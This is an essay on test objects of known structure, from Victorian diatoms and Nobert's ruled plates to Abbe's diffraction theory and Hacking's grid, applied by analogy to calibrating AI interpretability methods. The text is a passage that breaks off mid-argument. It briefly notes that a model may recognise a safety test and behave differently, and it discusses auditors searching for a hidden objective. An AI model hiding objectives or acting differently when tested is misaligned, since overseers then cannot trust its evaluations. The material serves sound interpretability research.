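# Test objects of known structure for calibrating microscopes and interpretability methods

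## What it means to test an instrument on an object of known structure

Scientists often try a new instrument on something they understand before using it to study something unfamiliar. A chemist runs a solution of known concentration through an analyser. Nineteenth-century microscopists looked at diatoms, single-celled algae with finely patterned shells, and at glass plates ruled with closely spaced lines. A test object is something people examine to learn about the instrument, taking the object's own structure as known. Researchers who study the insides of AI models now make test objects too. These are small networks, or altered copies of large ones, that contain something the researchers put there.

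Testing an instrument on an object of known structure helps when the instrument is the only way to observe a specimen. Its readings of the specimen cannot be checked independently, the way a tape measure can be checked against a second one. An artefact, which is a feature of the image or readout that comes from the instrument or the preparation rather than the specimen, can then look just like a discovery.

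The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how physicists distinguish a real result from an artefact. They change the specimen and watch for the predicted effect, or they use several instruments that work on different principles, since very different machines would hardly produce the same artefact by coincidence. When neither is possible, because only one kind of apparatus exists or the object is out of reach, they can still check whether the apparatus reproduces a known phenomenon. For a new type of spectrometer, that might be the Balmer series, a set of hydrogen lines with well-established wavelengths. If the lines appear at the right wavelengths, physicists have more reason to believe the spectra the machine gives for unknown substances; if they do not, there is good reason to doubt those spectra. An expected artefact can also serve as a check. Chemists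 who had to suspend an organic sample in oil paste looked for the oil's known spectrum superimposed on the sample's. These checks do not guarantee a correct result, and physicists who applied them have later turned out to be wrong.

### Calibration

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known inputs to learn where and how far the readings can be trusted. Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, defines calibration as the use of a "surrogate signal", a signal with known properties that stands in for the unknown one. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it in two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to known values, including the uncertainties in both, and the second uses that relation to turn later indications into measurement results. *Calibration* (Soler, Wieber and colleagues,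 2013) compares the two definitions and finds that both start from an object whose properties the experimenter already knows, and use the gap between the known value and the reading to judge and correct the instrument.

A made-up example shows the two steps. Suppose a chemist prepares standard solutions of 1, 2 and 4 milligrams per litre, and the instrument reads 7, 12 and 22. These points lie on a line with slope 5 and intercept 2. If an unknown sample reads 17, the formula for linear calibrations in *Appendix U. Measurement Calibration*, a University of Maryland guide, gives a concentration of (17 − 2) / 5 = 3 milligrams per litre. These standards give very little support for using the same line on a sample that reads 90, because the instrument's response may well stop being linear before that point.

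In machine learning, "calibration" usually has a narrower meaning. A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. This definition applies only to instruments that output probabilities, and an instrument can be useful without producing any.

### Misses and false alarms

The chemist measures how much of something is present. Many instruments detect only whether a structure is present, and the natural way to test them is on a set of objects that have the structure (positive controls) and a set that lack it (negative controls). A miss is a failure to report a structure that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a structure that is absent. The following example shows a hypothetical method tried on ten objects of each kind.

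| | Method reports the structure | Method reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten objects that have it | 8 correct detections | 2 misses |
| Ten objects that lack it | 3 false alarms | 7 correct rejections |

The lower row is easy to leave out, but the upper row is nearly uninformative without it, because a method that always answered "yes" would score ten out of ten there. Interpreting a single flag also requires knowing how common the structure is. If 10 of 1,000 unknown objects have it, then at the rates in the table the method flags 8 of those 10 and 297 of the other 990, so roughly one flag in 38 is correct. A null result, a search that finds nothing, lowers the chance that a given object has the structure from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, which is useful evidence but falls well short of proving that the structure is absent.

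Ten objects is also a small sample. A method whose true rate of false alarms is 26 per cent would still produce none on ten negative controls about one time in twenty.

A test can measure more than error rates. A physicist who sees the Balmer lines knows that the spectrometer works, at least on hydrogen. To find its resolution, the finest detail it can separate, the physicist needs a series of objects with smaller and smaller detail, until the instrument fails. Measuring an error rate requires many objects, including negative controls. People easily confuse these measurements, and can take one striking success, which shows that a method can work, as evidence that it usually does.

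### How anyone knows the structure

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer for the test object, and the knowledge can come from different places.

The structure of an object can be known because someone made the object to a plan. A chemist knows the concentration of a standard solution from having prepared it. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, based an argument for trusting microscopes on a tiny metal grid that a manufacturer had made to a known pattern. This kind of knowledge is especially useful because it does not depend on the instrument under test. It does depend on the object having been made as planned (the chemist relied on a balance to weigh the solute), and it covers only what the maker fixed.

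Astrophysicists calibrate detectors on stars and other celestial objects, even though nobody built these objects to a known design. Soler and colleagues describe choosing objects whose physical properties are already well known, which they call calibration sources, and using them to work out what a detector's output means. Those properties count as known because observers agree on them, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the observers share a flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises this as a general worry about accuracy, because averaging does not remove a bias common to all the measurements.

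The answer can also come from another instrument. The same encyclopedia article describes using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, and suggests calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer. Without that step the test seems circular, since a mercury thermometer works only because mercury expands when heated. The gas thermometer does not depend on that assumption. It is itself calibrated against an earlier standard, and so on down a chain to the primary standards that professional metrologists maintain.

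### Neural networks and the methods for reading them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Finetuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how an already trained network behaves. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. As it processes an input, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and anyone with a copy of the network can record all of them.

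Researchers can inspect a neural network's raw numbers more easily than biologists can inspect a cell, but the meaning of those numbers is not obvious. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the attempt to find out. Observing behaviour is not enough, because two networks may compute identical outputs in different ways, and a model may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it.

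Three kinds of method come up again and again:

- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, for instance the length of the sentence or the grammatical category of a word. As Barez and colleagues point out, a plain probe establishes only that the information is there to decode. The network may never use it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large stock. The hope is that each direction is one feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features in this way, with no labels to guide them.
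- Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out one computation. Researchers typically switch parts off, or swap in activations from a different input, and see what happens to the output.

In each case there is a gap between the method's output and what people conclude from it. Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's indication, which is a state of the instrument, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. A probe's score is an indication, while "the model knows it is being tested" is an outcome, and inferring it from the score requires many assumptions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Falsifiability is hard to achieve without ground truth, a known answer against which to score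 the method's output. A test object supplies ground truth, but how much depends on how it was made. Someone who sets every weight deliberately knows the mechanism, whereas someone who finetunes a model into a habit has direct knowledge only of the habit.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test whose readings would have been misleading. The test was meant to show whether certain directions in a model's activations, such as the one that separates refusing a request from complying, lie inside a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. It projects a direction onto the subspace and measures the length of the projection, which is 1 if the direction lies wholly inside and 0 if it lies wholly outside. Reblitz-Richardson ran it at the last position before the answer in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language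 model. The positive controls, which were moral directions held out one at a time from the set that defines the subspace, scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations had a 95th percentile of 0.557, so the test could not distinguish a direction that belonged in the subspace from a random one.

This happens because activations at that position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and a random direction in a space of that size projects onto any three-dimensional subspace with a typical length of √(3/14.7), about 0.45. A low score for refusal would have looked like evidence that refusal has nothing to do with morality, but it would have been uninformative. The paper is a single-author preprint from one research programme, and it establishes each of its six failures on only one or two of four models, so it does not show how common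 they are. Still, one such case is enough to show that a low reading is not evidence of absence when the positive control also fails.

A successful test can also mislead. *Pando* (2026) uses models trained on a decision rule that the testers know, and the task is to predict a model's answers to new inputs. If asking the model a few questions already reveals the rule, a method that looks inside the model may get credit for what the questioning found. The method's output cannot raise the best possible accuracy if it carries no information about the model's answer beyond what the earlier questions and answers, the model's explanation of itself and the new input already provide. The experimenters therefore keep the question record and the explanation the same when they compare methods, and they vary between comparisons whether the explanation is informative, absent or misleading.

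### The similarity premise

Even if a method passes a test with good controls and no leak, counting that success as evidence about an object of unknown structure requires a further assumption, called the similarity premise. It states that the test object resembles the real target in every respect that affects the instrument. For example, a ruled glass plate is very different from a living cell, but this doesn't matter if the differences don't affect the microscope.

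Ordinary measurement relies on the premise. Phillips, Estler and colleagues stress the conditions under which the calibration of a gauge or measuring instrument is valid. A steel rule calibrated at 20 °C expands by about a quarter of a millimetre per metre when used at 40 °C. The premise fails here, but this hardly matters because the user can calculate the correction from the law of thermal expansion.

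Without such a law, the failure can be large and go unnoticed. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) reports an example with methods that score how likely one gene is to regulate another. A fitted correction turns these scores into probabilities. Corrections fitted on one human cell line, K562, left an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.320 to 0.424 on a set of T cells, compared with 0.002 to 0.031 for corrections fitted on the T-cell data. This is calibration in the narrower, probabilistic sense, but here too the known case differed in an important way from the case it stood in for.

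Language models differ in these ways too. In Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension of the activations held 59 per cent of the variance. Nearly all random directions lined up with it, and the 95th percentile of their scores on the moral-subspace test rose to 0.92, which left almost no room for a real effect to stand out. In OLMo-3 the largest dimension held 1.4 per cent, and the problem did not arise. Someone who had validated the test on OLMo-3 and then run it on Qwen, another open model of about the same size, would have seen no sign of the problem in the output.

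In this example, anyone can measure the share of variance in one dimension on the model under study without knowing anything about what that model represents, so part of the similarity premise can be checked directly. But one has to know which properties to check, and so far the list seems to come mostly from failures that people have already run into.

Soler and colleagues regard calibration as simplest when scientists study a familiar kind of phenomenon with a standard instrument, and as more open to dispute when the instrument is new. Interpretability of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, lacks both a standard instrument and a familiar phenomenon, because the methods are young and nobody designed the models' internal structure in detail. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) considers an auditor who is looking for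 a hidden objective without knowing what it is or having any examples of it. The auditor uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper recommends ranking the oracle's answers by confidence and checking the top ones by hand. In its tests, the chance that a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one was over 0.66 for every oracle, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the answer in those tests was a secret word that the experimenters knew, so an auditor who relies on this figure when looking for an unknown objective also relies on the similarity premise.

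## Diatoms, insect scales and ruled glass plates in microscopy

In the 1820s London opticians began to make much better microscope objectives, the lenses nearest the specimen, but their customers had no agreed way to measure the improvement. A single glass lens bends blue light more than red, which puts coloured fringes around everything, and opticians were learning to cancel the fringes by combining lenses of different glass. C. R. Goring, a physician and amateur microscopist, commissioned one such objective from the optician William Tulley in 1824, according to Florida State University's *Friedrich Adolf Nobert (1806-1881)*. A maker could easily state a lens's magnification, but a lens that magnifies a great deal can still give a blurred image. Goring wanted specimens with detail that only a good lens would show.

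### Goring, Pritchard and the example of the telescope

The idea of test objects for microscopes appeared in print in 1827, though some sources date it to 1830. Goring published two papers on the subject in 1827, and the full title of the first, *On Mr. Tulley's thick aplanatic object-glasses, for diverging rays*, ends with the words "an account of a few microscopic test objects". *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* (2026), a conference abstract, states that Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard borrowed the concept from astronomy in 1830. Their first joint book came out that year, according to the Whipple Library's *Early 19th-century natural history and the diamond lens microscope*, and their 1832 book had test objects in its title. It seems that Goring introduced test objects on his own and that he and Pritchard then made them popular.

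Goring may not have been the first to try lenses on insect scales. The French optician Charles Chevalier claimed in 1839 that a man named Le Baillif had done it by 1823. But Chevalier was writing sixteen years later, and the physicist David Brewster had already credited Goring in 1831. Both statements appear in Janssens and Walker's *Note on the identification of the 'Podura' of Victorian instrument makers*.

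The astronomical model goes back at least to William Herschel, who in *On the Power of Penetrating into Space by Telescopes* (1800) distinguished a telescope's magnification from its "penetrating" power, the ability to reach faint and distant objects. He calculated penetrating power relative to the naked eye as √(x(A² − b²)) / a, where A is the diameter of the main mirror, b the diameter of the small mirror that blocks part of it, a the diameter of the pupil, and x the fraction of the light that remains after passing through the mirrors and eyepiece. For a 12-inch mirror with a 1.5-inch obstruction, a pupil of 0.2 inches and x = 0.429, the formula gives about 39.

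Herschel then compared telescopes on the same objects in the sky. Through a telescope with a penetrating power of 20, he could only just make out a few stars in a nebula near 5 Serpentis, even when he raised the magnification to 460. Through one with a penetrating power of 29, he resolved the whole nebula into stars at a magnification of only 250, so the improvement could not have come from higher magnification.

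Goring's second paper of 1827 offered objects for testing the "defining and penetrating power" of microscopes, a phrase borrowed from Herschel. Walker, in *Exploring classic insect test objects for the optical microscope* (2015), reads Goring's "penetrating power" as what people now call resolution, whereas Herschel had been concerned with gathering light. Both men argued against judging an instrument by its magnification.

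According to the Whipple Library, the underlying aim of the 1830 book was to raise microscopy to the standing of astronomy. Astronomers also had a practical advantage over microscopists, since anyone with a telescope can point it at the same nebula or close pair of stars. Abbott, in *Nobert's Test Plate, Moller's Diatom Type Slide, and Modern Microscopes* (1869), still described separating fine lines as the exact parallel of separating double stars.

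### Ranking lenses with scales and diatoms

*Test Objects*, a page by a collector of antique microscopes, lists scales from the wings of the cabbage butterfly, a bat's hair, the tip of a moss leaf and the foot of a bluebottle among Goring's objects of 1827. In his most instructive experiment, Goring viewed one scale of the blue butterfly *Morpho menelaus* through the same objective at seven apertures, from a fifth of the lens's clear diameter up to the whole. As the aperture grew, the coarse lines along the scale appeared first, and the finer lines across it appeared only at full aperture. Since the lens and the specimen stayed the same, this was evidence that the width of the cone of light entering the objective governs how much detail it can show. Nobody could explain the effect until about half a century later.

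Pritchard ranked objects by difficulty and judged a microscope by how little magnification it needed to show a given object. He noticed that improvements in the microscope tended to follow the discovery of a harder object. The hardest on his list was the scale of a springtail, a tiny jumping insect that microscopists called *Podura*. The entomologist Thomas Carpenter had found the insect in his wine cellar in the 1820s while looking for something difficult enough to help opticians improve their microscopes.

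As lenses improved, the old test objects became less useful for telling them apart. John Quekett wrote in 1848 that the cross-lines of the *Morpho* scale had once required a good quarter-inch objective, but that a half-inch, a weaker lens, now showed them readily. Microscopists turned to diatoms instead. Abbott recounts that in 1844 a microscopist from Hull named Sollitt brought a diatom to London and showed the optician Andrew Ross its lines with an eighth-inch objective. Ross could not bring them out with a very fine twelfth-inch he had just finished, although it was the more powerful lens.

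This kind of comparison works without anyone knowing what the diatom looks like, as long as both lenses are tested on the same specimen and the one showing more detail is the better lens. Sollitt's demonstration met the first condition because he had brought the slide with him. Observers in different cities had to rely on different specimens of the same kind, and those varied. Abbott reports that the lines in *Navicula rhomboides* ranged from 30 to 50 in a thousandth of an inch. A half-inch objective could therefore resolve some specimens, while others needed a tenth-inch or stronger.

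Pritchard had already warned that many *Podura* scales, "especially the French ones", were so easy to resolve that a common instrument might pass for a superior one. The identity of the insects was also uncertain. Janssens and Walker compared the early descriptions and conclude that microscopists before 1832 were looking at two different springtails under the same name. Walker found a similar problem with *Morpho menelaus*. The loose scales on slides from the 1830s to about 1860 match the old drawings of the test object, but not the scales of the butterfly that has that name today.

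### What a *Podura* scale looks like

The second condition, that more detail means a better lens, is harder to defend because some of the detail may be an artefact. Microscopists disagreed about the markings on a *Podura* scale. In 1828 the editor Thomas Gill described delicate wavy lines, visible only with a good instrument and careful lighting. In 1830 Brewster reported a set of lengthwise lines in addition to two diagonal sets. In 1832 Pritchard drew curved lines but cautioned that they were "appearances only".

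Better objectives replaced the lines with rows of separate marks shaped like exclamation marks, and for many microscopists a crisp exclamation mark became the sign of a good lens. In 1869 G. W. Royston-Pigott announced that the exclamation marks were themselves an illusion and that a properly corrected lens showed rows of beads. Others, Francis Wenham among them, thought that the beads were the illusion. The two sides could not settle this by finding out which lens was better, since each judged the lenses by whether they showed the structure it believed in. (Hacking later met a general form of this difficulty with his metal grid.)

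Electron micrographs show that the marks are tiny spines, according to *Scale of Podura*, another of the collector's pages. The exclamation marks were therefore closer to the truth than the wavy lines. Janssens and Walker also tried to reproduce the early mistake. They took a drawing of a springtail scale, published in 1873, blurred it digitally to imitate poor optics, and got wavy lines like Pritchard's. They call this proof that the curved lines were not real. It shows that poor optics could have produced the lines, though they started from a drawing, not a scale.

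Silverfish scales were another favourite test object, but a less reliable one. *Scale of Lepisma Saccharina* reports that electron microscopy showed their beading and cross-striations to be artefacts, probably caused by interference and refraction in the scale. The collector notes on the same page that the cross-striations appear once the objective exceeds a certain aperture. If that is reliable, a microscopist could use the striations to recognise a wide-aperture lens while mistaking them for real structure. A test object can rank instruments without showing that any of them gives an accurate image.

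The diatom *Pleurosigma angulatum* showed the problem more clearly. Its glassy shell has three sets of fine lines that cross at 60 degrees, and a good objective resolves them into a regular array of dots. The dots are white on a dark ground at one focus, and a slight turn of the screw replaces them with equally sharp black dots on a light ground. *Test Objects* lists distinct white and black dots together as what a good lens should show. This works as a test of lenses, but a microscopist can't tell from a dot's colour whether it is a hole or a bump, and has no obvious reason to prefer one focus over the other. In 1889, more than thirty years after *Pleurosigma* had become a standard test, T. F. Smith was still publishing on the "ultimate structure" of its shell.

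### Nobert's plates

Friedrich Adolph Nobert, a clockmaker's son from the Baltic coast of Germany, concluded that natural objects could not serve as a proper standard because they vary. He already had a machine for dividing circles into equal parts, which he used for scientific instruments. He attached a carefully positioned diamond point to this machine and cut sets of parallel lines into glass. The machine set the spacing of the lines, so Nobert knew what it should be without using a microscope.

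Nobert's first plate, made in 1845, had ten bands of lines. The spacing was constant within each band and shrank from 1/1000 of a Paris line in the first band to 1/4000 in the last. The Paris line is an old French unit of 2.256 millimetres, so the spacings run from 2.256 micrometres down to 0.564. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a human hair is very roughly 70 micrometres thick.) The Antiques Trade Gazette's *Why a Nobert slide rules* reports that a surviving slide of about that date is inscribed "1/12000 1/48000 Paris". These are the same spacings in Paris inches, since a Paris inch has twelve lines.

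Nobert sold a plate with each of his microscopes and made finer ones as lenses improved. The spacing in the finest band was 1/8000 of a line (0.282 micrometres) on the thirty-band plate of 1855 and 1/10,000 of a line (0.226 micrometres) on the nineteen-band plate of 1861. On his last plate, from 1873, it averaged about 0.11 micrometres.

A plate of this kind can measure resolution because its bands form a graded series, whereas a single butterfly scale gives little more than a pass or a fail. Unlike any diatom, the plate also has a definite number of lines in each band, which the maker has published.

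In *Remarks on the nineteen-band Test-plate of Nobert* (1868), the US Army surgeon J. J. Woodward used those numbers to show that several microscopists, including himself, had been deceived. Charles Stodder of Boston had announced that he and a colleague named Greenleaf saw the nineteenth band satisfactorily, although the best European observers had stopped at the fourteenth or fifteenth. They had not counted the lines, and Stodder thought counting them was impossible. To count the lines, Woodward set up the microscope in a dark room, projected the band onto a sheet of plate glass, and moved a magnifier with a black point on it across the glass from line to line. His colleague Edward Curtis photographed the bands.

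The counts rose steadily, as they should, to 46 lines in the fifteenth band. Beyond that, Woodward and Curtis still saw clear lines and had taken them for real. But one photograph of the seventeenth band showed 30 lines and another showed 40, where Nobert had ruled 51. False lines could also appear in a band the lens could resolve. Woodward's good photograph of the thirteenth band showed the correct 40 lines, while two imperfect ones showed 25 and 16. A band is about 12.6 micrometres wide, so the false lines were about 0.5 and 0.8 micrometres apart, instead of the true 0.32.

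An early photograph had shown 37 lines in the sixteenth band and 40 in the seventeenth. Both counts were wrong. Woodward and Curtis supposed that part of each band was out of focus. Nobert supposed that Curtis had photographed the twelfth to fifteenth bands by mistake, which was a sensible guess because the twelfth band has 37 lines and the thirteenth has 40. But Curtis had not made that mistake, and Woodward accepted that the lines were spurious only after further photographs showed different counts for the same band.

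All of this depends on Nobert having ruled the lines he said he ruled. He kept his method secret, and the botanists Carl Nägeli and Simon Schwendener objected that no machine could make the bands on two plates completely identical. But the anatomist Max Schultze compared three of the plates and found them astonishingly alike. Counting the lines also gave some independent support. Abbott reports that the fifteenth band should have 90,074 lines to the inch and that one observer measured 91,545. A miscount of one line in 46 would be enough to produce this 1.6 per cent difference.

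Woodward could only extrapolate to the last four bands. Since the first fifteen were as Nobert had described them, he believed that the others were too and that a better lens would show it. In 1869 he became the first to resolve the nineteenth band, according to Luminous-Lint, a website on the history of photography. His five counts averaged 110,820 lines to the inch against Nobert's 112,668, again a difference of less than one line in the band. *An electron microscopical examination of Nobert's ten-band test-plate* (Bradbury and Turner, 1965) reports on the earliest design.

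### How a lens forms an image of fine lines

Abbott collected the opinions of experts who had put the limit of such improvements at between 75,000 and 84,000 lines to the inch, but by the time he wrote, others claimed to have passed it. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe, who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, explained what the limit was and why it existed.

Abbe showed that a microscope's image of fine, regular detail cannot be explained only by the lens collecting light from each point of the specimen and bringing it together again. An example is a grating, a row of parallel lines a distance d apart, with a beam of light of wavelength λ shining straight up through it.

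1. Light spreads out from every gap between the lines. Waves from neighbouring gaps reinforce each other only in directions where their paths differ by a whole number of wavelengths. The light therefore leaves the grating as a direct beam with a series of separate diffracted beams on either side, at angles θ given by sin θ = mλ/d, where m is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The finer the grating, the wider the angles.
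2. The objective admits the beams that fall within its aperture and loses the others. It brings each admitted beam to a bright spot just behind the lens. A microscopist can see these spots by taking out the eyepiece and looking down the tube.
3. Beyond the spots the beams spread out, overlap and interfere with one another, and the pattern of interference is the image. The direct beam and one of its neighbours together produce light and dark stripes that correspond to the spacing d. Additional beams sharpen the stripes and give them their proper shape.
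4. If only the direct beam gets through, it has nothing to interfere with. The field is evenly bright and the lines are absent, however much the eyepiece magnifies.

The limit follows from the second and third steps. To show the right spacing, the objective must admit the direct beam and at least one neighbour. The best arrangement is to tilt the illumination until the direct beam just enters at one edge of the aperture and the diffracted beam just enters at the other. The numerical aperture, NA for short, is n sin α, where α is the half-angle of the widest cone of light that the objective accepts and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the specimen. The sines of the two beams can then differ by at most 2 NA (with the factor n included), and since they differ by λ/d, the finest spacing that the lens can resolve is

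d = λ / (2 NA).

When the light comes straight up, the direct beam sits in the middle of the aperture and the finest resolvable spacing is λ/NA, twice the λ/(2NA) possible with slanting light. This explains why slanting light brought out the lines on difficult objects, as microscopists had already found by trial.

The table applies the formula to Nobert's nineteen-band plate for green light (wavelength 0.55 micrometres). Band k of the plate has a spacing of 1/(1000 + 500(k − 1)) of a Paris line.

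| Numerical aperture | Finest spacing (micrometres) | Last band resolved | Spacing of that band | Spacing of the next band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 3rd | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 7th | 0.564 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 14th | 0.301 | 0.282 |
| 1.20 | 0.229 | 18th | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The seventh band has the same spacing as the tenth and finest band of Nobert's first plate, from 1845, so an objective with an NA of 0.5 can just resolve every band on that plate. These limits assume a perfect lens and the best possible lighting, and a real lens may do worse.

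This explained several things that had puzzled microscopists. In air n is 1, so the NA of a dry lens cannot exceed 1, and the finest spacing it can resolve in green light is 0.275 micrometres, or about 92,000 lines to the inch. The experts Abbott quotes were nearly right about the dry lenses they were used to. Abbott thought angular aperture could not be what mattered, because dry lenses already reached 170 degrees, nearly the maximum, yet immersion lenses, which have a film of water between the glass and the specimen, did better. In the trials he describes, dry objectives separated the lines as far as the twelfth band and immersion objectives as far as the fifteenth. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so an immersion lens can reach a higher NA at a smaller angle.

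The required NA also depends on the colour of the light. Woodward had filtered his sunlight through a blue copper solution. The nineteenth band requires an NA of 1.0 in blue light of 0.45 micrometres and 1.22 in green light.

Light microscopes could not resolve the finest band of the 1873 plate. Its lines were about 0.11 micrometres apart, and even with violet light of 0.40 micrometres and an oil-immersion lens of NA 1.4, the limit is 0.143 micrometres. Nobody saw the lines until the electron microscope, which works at far shorter wavelengths, so for most of a century people believed in them solely because of how Nobert had made them.

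### Sharp images with the wrong spacing

If the image is formed by the beams that reach it, removing selected beams should change the image without anyone touching the specimen. Abbe changed the image this way by placing small screens with slits behind the objective, where each beam comes to its own spot.

A grating with a spacing of 2 micrometres, lit with light of wavelength 0.5 micrometres, sends out diffracted beams at angles whose sines are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on each side. An objective with an NA of 0.8 admits them all, and the image correctly shows lines 2 micrometres apart. If a screen blocks the first and third beams on each side, only the direct beam and the second pair remain, at sines of 0 and ±0.5. A grating with a spacing of 1 micrometre would send beams into the lens in exactly these directions, so the image shows sharp lines 1 micrometre apart, twice as many as the specimen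 has. The lines remain when an observer refocuses or changes the eyepiece.

Blocking the direct beam and leaving only the first pair also doubles the number of lines. The two beams add up to a wave proportional to cos(2πx/d), where x is the position across the grating. The eye responds to intensity, which is proportional to the square of this, and cos²(2πx/d) repeats every d/2. A crossed grating has two sets of lines that form small squares. If the screen passes only a diagonal row of spots, the image shows diagonal lines, although the grating has none.

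Even in normal use, without slits, the rim of every objective blocks the beams at the widest angles, which carry the information about shape in fine structures. The three sets of lines in *Pleurosigma* produce six inner beams around the direct one. A lens that admits only those seven can show the positions of the dots, but not whether each dot is round or hexagonal, which depends on beams further out. A crisp, regular image may therefore be compatible with many different structures, and slits or an unlucky setting may also make its spacing wrong.

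The same theory explains why the dots change from white to black. Suppose the six inner beams are equally strong and much weaker than the direct beam. The brightness at a point is then roughly a constant plus a multiple of cos φ × S, where φ is the phase difference between the direct beam and the other six, and S is the sum of three cosines, one for each set of lines. S rises to 3 at the centre of each dot and falls to −1.5 between the dots.

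Moving the focus changes φ, because the slanting beams run at a different angle from the direct one. The centres are bright when cos φ is positive and dark when it is negative, and the pattern nearly vanishes when cos φ is zero. For lines about 0.53 micrometres apart, seen in green light with an oil-immersion lens, I find that moving the focus by about two-thirds of a micrometre is enough to turn one image into its opposite.

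Abbe's theory does not explain exactly how Woodward's false lines arose. Under the theory, a long, perfect grating too fine for the lens to resolve should give a blank field. A real band has only a few dozen lines, with edges and small ruling errors, and the false lines probably came from some combination of these with the focus and the slanting light. Woodward could still tell that the lines were false because he had Nobert's number to compare them with. Someone looking at a diatom had no such number, and could at best vary the focus, lighting and aperture and distrust whatever changed.

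### Training observers and starting arguments

Herschel had said that other observers should work through all the easier nebulae before judging one especially difficult one. Microscopists used test objects for similar practice. A beginner with a *Podura* scale had to learn how to focus, how far to tilt the light and from which side, and could tell from published descriptions when he or she had succeeded. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* describes training novices and displaying test objects at soirées and public screenings as uses that historians have not fully appreciated.

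A student who practises until the expected pattern appears may be learning to produce an artefact. Nobert's plates reduced this risk because observers could count the lines they saw and compare the total with the known number of ruled lines.

They also gave people in different countries something definite to disagree about. Woodward could challenge Stodder and Greenleaf to count their lines or photograph them, and he sent his own photographs to the journal and to Nobert. F. A. P. Barnard, who owned the plate Woodward had studied, had been cited as a witness to the nineteenth band. He wrote that his opinions were not fully matured and that he would look again. The quarrel over *Podura* beads probably could not have moved so quickly, because neither side could name an observation that the other would accept as decisive.

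Microscopists also argued over test objects, disagreeing about which lenses were better, what the limits of the light microscope were and how difficult the objects really were to resolve. Some thought the pursuit had become excessive, and one naturalist wrote in 1869 of "diatomaniacal studies". A more serious complaint was that makers were improving their lenses for the test at the expense of other qualities. A wide aperture helps to resolve fine lines, but it reduces the depth of the specimen in focus at one time, which matters when studying thick tissue. In 1857 a reviewer praised William Carpenter, the author of a popular manual, for reminding lens makers that by perfecting one quality they might sacrifice others of equal worth. T. F. Smith took the opposite view in 1889, complaining that people regarded students of diatoms as triflers when the effort to resolve diatoms had done so much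 to produce the modern objective.

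## Hacking's grid and the circularity objection

People believed that Nobert's finest lines existed because they knew how he had made them. In *Microscopes* (1983), a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking based his argument for trusting microscopes on the same kind of knowledge.

Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen, whose book *The Scientific Image* (1980) defended constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* defines this as the view that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, and van Fraassen counts as observable only what a human being could perceive without instruments. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a blood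 platelet does not. A constructive empiricist can therefore use the theory of platelets without believing in what a microscope seems to show inside one.

### Dense bodies in blood platelets

Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, show small dots under a low-power electron microscope. Biologists call the dots dense bodies because they are visible in the electron beam without staining. The dots moved and changed in density as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they mattered to the biology of blood. But they might have been artefacts of the electron microscope.

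Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, Richard Skaer, looked for the same dots with a fluorescence microscope, which forms an image from light given off by a stained specimen. To compare the two images, he had to find the same slice of the same platelet under both instruments. Microscopists use a small metal grid for this. Someone draws a very large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in the corner of each square, and the manufacturer shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Hacking describes the finished grids as barely visible to the naked eye.

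Skaer took electron micrographs of slices mounted on such grids, chose the slices in which the dots formed a striking pattern, and prepared them for the fluorescence microscope. If a slice lay in square P in the electron micrograph, he could find it in square P in the fluorescence picture, and the dots were in the same places in both. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but within five minutes of examining the pictures he knew he was wrong.

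The grid served here to identify locations, not to test either microscope. Any fixed marks that an observer could tell apart would have worked.

### The argument from coincidence

Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both processes repeatedly produced the same arrangement of dots and the dots were still artefacts.

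Suppose a slice has five dots and each instrument's picture is sharp enough to distinguish 100 positions. If the five dots in each picture were in random positions, independent of the other picture, all five would match by coincidence about once in 75 million trials.

This figure applies only to independent errors. A clump that formed during cutting or drying would appear at the same place in both pictures, because it really would be in the slice. The match is therefore strong evidence against an artefact of the electron microscope but much weaker evidence against an artefact of the preparation. The match also doesn't show what the dots are. Hacking accepts this, and claims only that several techniques make some structural feature of the cell visible.

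### The argument of the grid

Hacking then turned to the grid itself. Van Fraassen trusts telescopes because people could travel to what they show. Nobody can travel to the microscopic world, but people can make a large object small. The argument runs roughly as follows:

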